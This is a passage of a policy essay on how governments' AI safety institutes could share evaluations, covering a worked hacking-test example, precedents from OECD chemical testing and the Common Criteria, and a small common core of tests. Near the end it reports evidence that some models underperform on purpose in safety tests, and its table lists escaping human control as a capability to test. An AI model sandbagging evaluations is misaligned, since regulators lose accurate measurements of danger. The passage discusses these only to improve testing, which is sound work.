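- Coordination means that each body adapts its work so that the results fit together and neither duplicates the other needlessly.
- Communication means that they keep each other informed without expecting the other to change anything.
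- Separation means that each acts alone, because the information is sensitive, priorities differ or resources are short.

They suggest that other groups of institutes could use the same scheme. The table shows how it would apply to the six things governments could agree on. This division of labour is a reconstruction, but it follows their advice on standards and thresholds.

| Object of agreement | What governments share | What stays national | Main level |
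|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Definitions of terms such as "target" and "accuracy" | The terms that each country's law uses | Collaboration |
| Methods | Scoring, record-keeping and the reporting of uncertainty | Prompts and settings that suit the purpose | Collaboration |
| Targets | A short common core, and definitions that others can borrow | All other choices | Coordination |
| Test items | Tasks for the core, with controlled access | Tasks based on local languages, services and secrets | Coordination, or separation if the tasks are sensitive |
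| Thresholds | Research on how to set them | The level at which a government acts | Separation |
| Decisions | News of what each government did | The decision itself | Communication |

Thurnherr and colleagues recommend collaboration mainly where little is sensitive, where the problem is urgent or where one institute can't solve it alone. Hacking only partly fits these criteria because it is an urgent and widely shared problem but also a highly sensitive one. They propose that institutes run joint tests after a model's release, when the public already has access to it, and keep tests that need secret information or special access separate. Institutes could also agree on how to define and score a hacking test, then each run it privately.

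They list mutual recognition of results as a possible form of collaboration, and they want the two bodies to interpret the same results separately when the method is uncertain. Both ideas seem right. Britain could, for instance, accept that a French test was sound and still disagree with France about what the results meant.

A renewed British and Canadian partnership from October 2026 combines several of these levels. In the text The St Kitts Nevis Observer published, the two governments promise to develop "interoperable standards" so that each can recognise good security practice in the other. They will hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods and advanced models' capabilities, and share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They promise only to explore coordinated evaluations and to identify areas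 where common international standards might come later.

The partnership is quite close to the compromise, because interoperable standards don't have to be identical and it doesn't commit either government to a list of capabilities. But Britain and Canada already trust each other with military secrets, so even if the partnership succeeds, the same approach might not work for ten governments.

### One hacking test, three governments

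Governments with different purposes could all get useful results from one test. In an invented example, three governments agree on 100 hacking tasks and an automatic check of whether each attack worked. They run each task ten times, record every attempt, and keep separate tasks for practice.

The first user is a regulator that can require stronger safeguards before a model goes on sale. It wants to know what a patient attacker could achieve with the model's help, and will require those safeguards if the model solves 60% or more of the tasks at least once.

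In another country, a cyber-defence agency has no power over the developer but can order hospitals to disconnect weak systems. It cares about the version the public can use and will act if that version succeeds on at least 25% of attempts.

A digital ministry in a third country might use the model to look for weaknesses in its own websites. It would consider doing so only if the model solved at least 80% of the tasks every time.

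The regulator tests the model first, with the safeguards off and the best prompts it can find. It gets these results:

| Successes in ten attempts | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 0 | 25 |

The model solved 75% of the tasks at least once and 40% every time. It succeeded on 515 of the 1,000 attempts, or 51.5%. All three figures come from the same records and the same scoring. The Network advises evaluators to choose how to combine attempts based on what they want to measure, and to report that choice.

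The regulator should act. Its 75% figure has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the true value is probably above its 60% threshold. If the threshold had been 70%, the regulator would have needed more tasks to be confident.

The cyber-defence agency can reuse the tasks, the software and the scoring, but it can't use the 51.5% directly, because the public version refuses some requests. The public version will probably do no better than that, since the regulator was trying to get the best performance. If the regulator had found success on only 10% of attempts, the agency could have stopped there. With a result of 51.5%, it has to test the public version. If that version succeeds on 18% of attempts, which is below the agency's threshold, the agency should still find out how easily an attacker could get around the safeguards, and add some tasks based on the software that its hospitals use.

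The digital ministry can probably reject the model without running a full test, since 40% is far below 80%. But settings that help a model succeed at least once in ten attempts may also make it more erratic. A few attempts on ordinary settings would show whether that explains the low result. If the model had passed, the ministry would have had to test it on its own websites and count false alarms, which the shared tasks don't measure.

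The other two governments could calculate their own measures from the regulator's work only because they had more than its headline figure of 75%. ISED recommends that evaluators report the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It also distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public, trusted governments and developers. The regulator could publish the table of successes, give trusted governments the records of the attacks, and tell the developer which weaknesses to fix.

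The example also assumes that the governments agreed on the tasks, so they had already given up some freedom to choose targets. If each had written its own hacking tasks under the same rules, the ministry couldn't have calculated its figure from the regulator's test, even with perfect records.

### Mutual recognition in chemicals and computer security

If governments choose their targets freely, shared methods might produce well-documented results that nobody can compare. Governments have faced this problem before, when testing chemicals and certifying the security of computer products.

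The OECD Council adopted its decision on the mutual acceptance of data for chemicals in 1981. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, the other members have to accept the data when they assess the chemical. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in several countries therefore doesn't have to repeat a safety test in each. The OECD estimates that the system saves governments and companies more than €300 million a year.

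Governments have to accept the data but can draw different conclusions from it. In one standard test, a laboratory keeps fish for 96 hours in water containing a chemical and finds the concentration that kills half of them. A country with valuable salmon rivers can ban the chemical while another permits it, and both can rely on the same figure.

The OECD precedent supports a catalogue of common tests from which each government can choose, rather than shared methods with each government designing its own tests. Each OECD guideline specifies what the laboratory measures as well as how. Countries decide which tests to require, and when two of them require the fish test, they get the same measurement. In AI terms, they share targets and something close to test items, as well as methods.

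Mutual acceptance of chemical test data also depends on conditions that AI testing lacks. A chemical is much the same substance in every laboratory, but an AI model's score depends on its prompts and settings. Unlike a chemical, a model can also be trained to do well on a test, and its developer may change it soon after it is tested. Chemical companies also wanted mutual acceptance because the law required them to submit data, and repeating tests cost them money. Most governments don't require AI developers to submit anything to an institute.

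Governments also had to make sure they could trust the laboratories. American regulators introduced rules on good laboratory practice after they found that a large testing company, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, had falsified data. In 1989 the OECD Council required members to monitor their laboratories through inspections and audits. No comparable international system exists for AI evaluators, although AEF-1 and the Californian law are early steps towards one.

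The Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of computer products, is a purer example of this compromise. It gives evaluators a shared vocabulary and method. For each product, a document called a security target lists the protections the product is supposed to provide, and a laboratory checks them. An assurance level from 1 to 7 indicates how thorough the check was.

Two products could therefore have the same level even though laboratories had checked them for different things. Windows 2000 got a level 4 certificate in 2002 under requirements that assumed its users were well managed and not hostile. A buyer who saw only the level might have thought the product could withstand a determined attacker, which the laboratory hadn't set out to establish.

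For years, the participating governments recognised one another's certificates up to level 4, whatever the product's security target. Under the 2014 version of their agreement, the Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates, they recognise certificates only up to level 2 unless the product meets a common set of requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. International groups of specialists write these requirements. A government can also refuse to recognise a certificate if it is considering the product for use with classified information.

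This is good evidence for the objection. More than 20 governments had shared a method while the protections varied from product to product, and they decided to reserve the fullest recognition for products with common requirements. But those requirements can still differ between types of product, such as firewalls and printers, and a government can still decide which products to buy.

The comparison with product certification is weakest for dangerous capabilities. Specialists can write down what a firewall should block, but nobody can list every attack that a new AI model might invent. A firewall's manufacturer wants the certificate because it helps sales, while an AI developer may not want proof that its model is good at inventing attacks. A certificate also applies to only one version of a product, and developers may replace a model within months. Requirements that took specialists two years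 to write could be out of date before anyone used them.

Despite these differences, both precedents suggest that shared methods are enough for one government to understand another's test, but that the two governments usually must also agree on what to test before one can use the other's result in place of its own.

### A small common core

The institutes could meet this condition by agreeing on a short list of capabilities they all want measured, with common tasks for each, and letting each country choose the rest. Each capability on the list would have to be defined narrowly, for example as "breaking into a simulated company network without active defenders". "Cyber" would be too vague, because CAISI's two kinds of hacking test ranked the same models differently.

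A capability belongs in the core if the harm crosses borders, several governments already want to measure it, and a test means roughly the same thing in every country. Few capabilities meet all of these conditions. This is one way to sort the candidates:

| Candidate | Reason to share it | Main difficulty | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Attacks cross borders, and many institutes already test for it | Methods for agents aren't settled | Core |
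| Help with chemical and biological weapons | The same danger faces every country | The tasks could help an attacker | Core, with a few institutes holding the tasks |
| Escaping human control | The harm could be widespread and irreversible | Experts are still working out how to test for it | Trial before it enters the core |
| Persuasion | Foreign campaigns can target any country | Results depend on language and culture | Optional catalogue |
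| General reasoning and knowledge | States without an institute could use the results | Scores inform few specific decisions | Optional catalogue |
| Quality of public services | Countries can learn from one another's methods | Products and users differ | National |

The optional catalogue would work like the OECD's test guidelines. No government would have to measure persuasion, but one that did would have a ready definition and a test that others had used. The catalogue could also include general scales like ADeLe's, once their makers had updated them.

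National additions would remain important. UK AISI and the British government's Future of Work Unit ran a randomised trial with 500 people to measure how much an advanced model helped with common office tasks. Tidler and colleagues report that the quality of the work rose by 25% on average and productivity by 61%, although planning and other open-ended tasks showed no significant gain. The French government runs compar:IA, which collects people's preferences between AI answers, mostly in French. Britain doesn't need the French results for its own security. But another country's labour ministry could repeat the British trial if UK AISI described it well, so shared methods are useful even outside the core.

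A small core would also take little work to run if members accepted one another's results. If the core had three tests and all ten members ran them on each new model, that would take 30 runs. If only two members ran each test, so that they could check each other, it would take six. The institutes would have to decide who tests what, as Thurnherr and colleagues recommend, and the two members running each test would need access to the model.

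The contents of the core may influence what developers build. Dave and colleagues simulated AI companies, customers, investors and a regulator reacting to test scores. The benchmarks put more weight on reasoning and coding than customers did, so a company that followed the scores invested in the wrong mix of abilities for its customers. Hiding the questions narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers chose many of the simulation's rules themselves and use it to suggest hypotheses, so the results are only weak evidence about real companies.

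Developers may have the opposite incentive when a test measures dangerous capabilities. A developer that fears restrictions has reason to prefer a low score on hacking, though it may want a high one to sell the model to defenders. Models themselves may also underperform. According to Tidler and colleagues, the 2026 International AI Safety Report cites evidence that some have begun to do so in safety tests. The institutes that ran the core would therefore need to look for unexpectedly weak results as carefully as for unexpectedly strong ones. This is another reason to have a second institute repeat each test with its own prompts.

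The institutes would also need to replace the tests regularly. Tidler and colleagues describe an analysis of 60 benchmarks in which half had become too easy to separate the best models. Older and smaller benchmarks were the most affected, and keeping the questions private did not reliably prevent the problem. With only three or four tests in the core, the institutes would have the resources to write new tasks every year.

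The core would be hard to keep small, because each government would want to add capabilities and removing one could look like declaring it safe. The members could limit the core's growth by giving every entry an expiry date, so that it dropped out unless they renewed it. Without such a limit, an institute with little money might spend its whole budget on the core. If richer members already ran those tests and shared the results, the institute would do better to test the systems that its own hospitals and ministries use.
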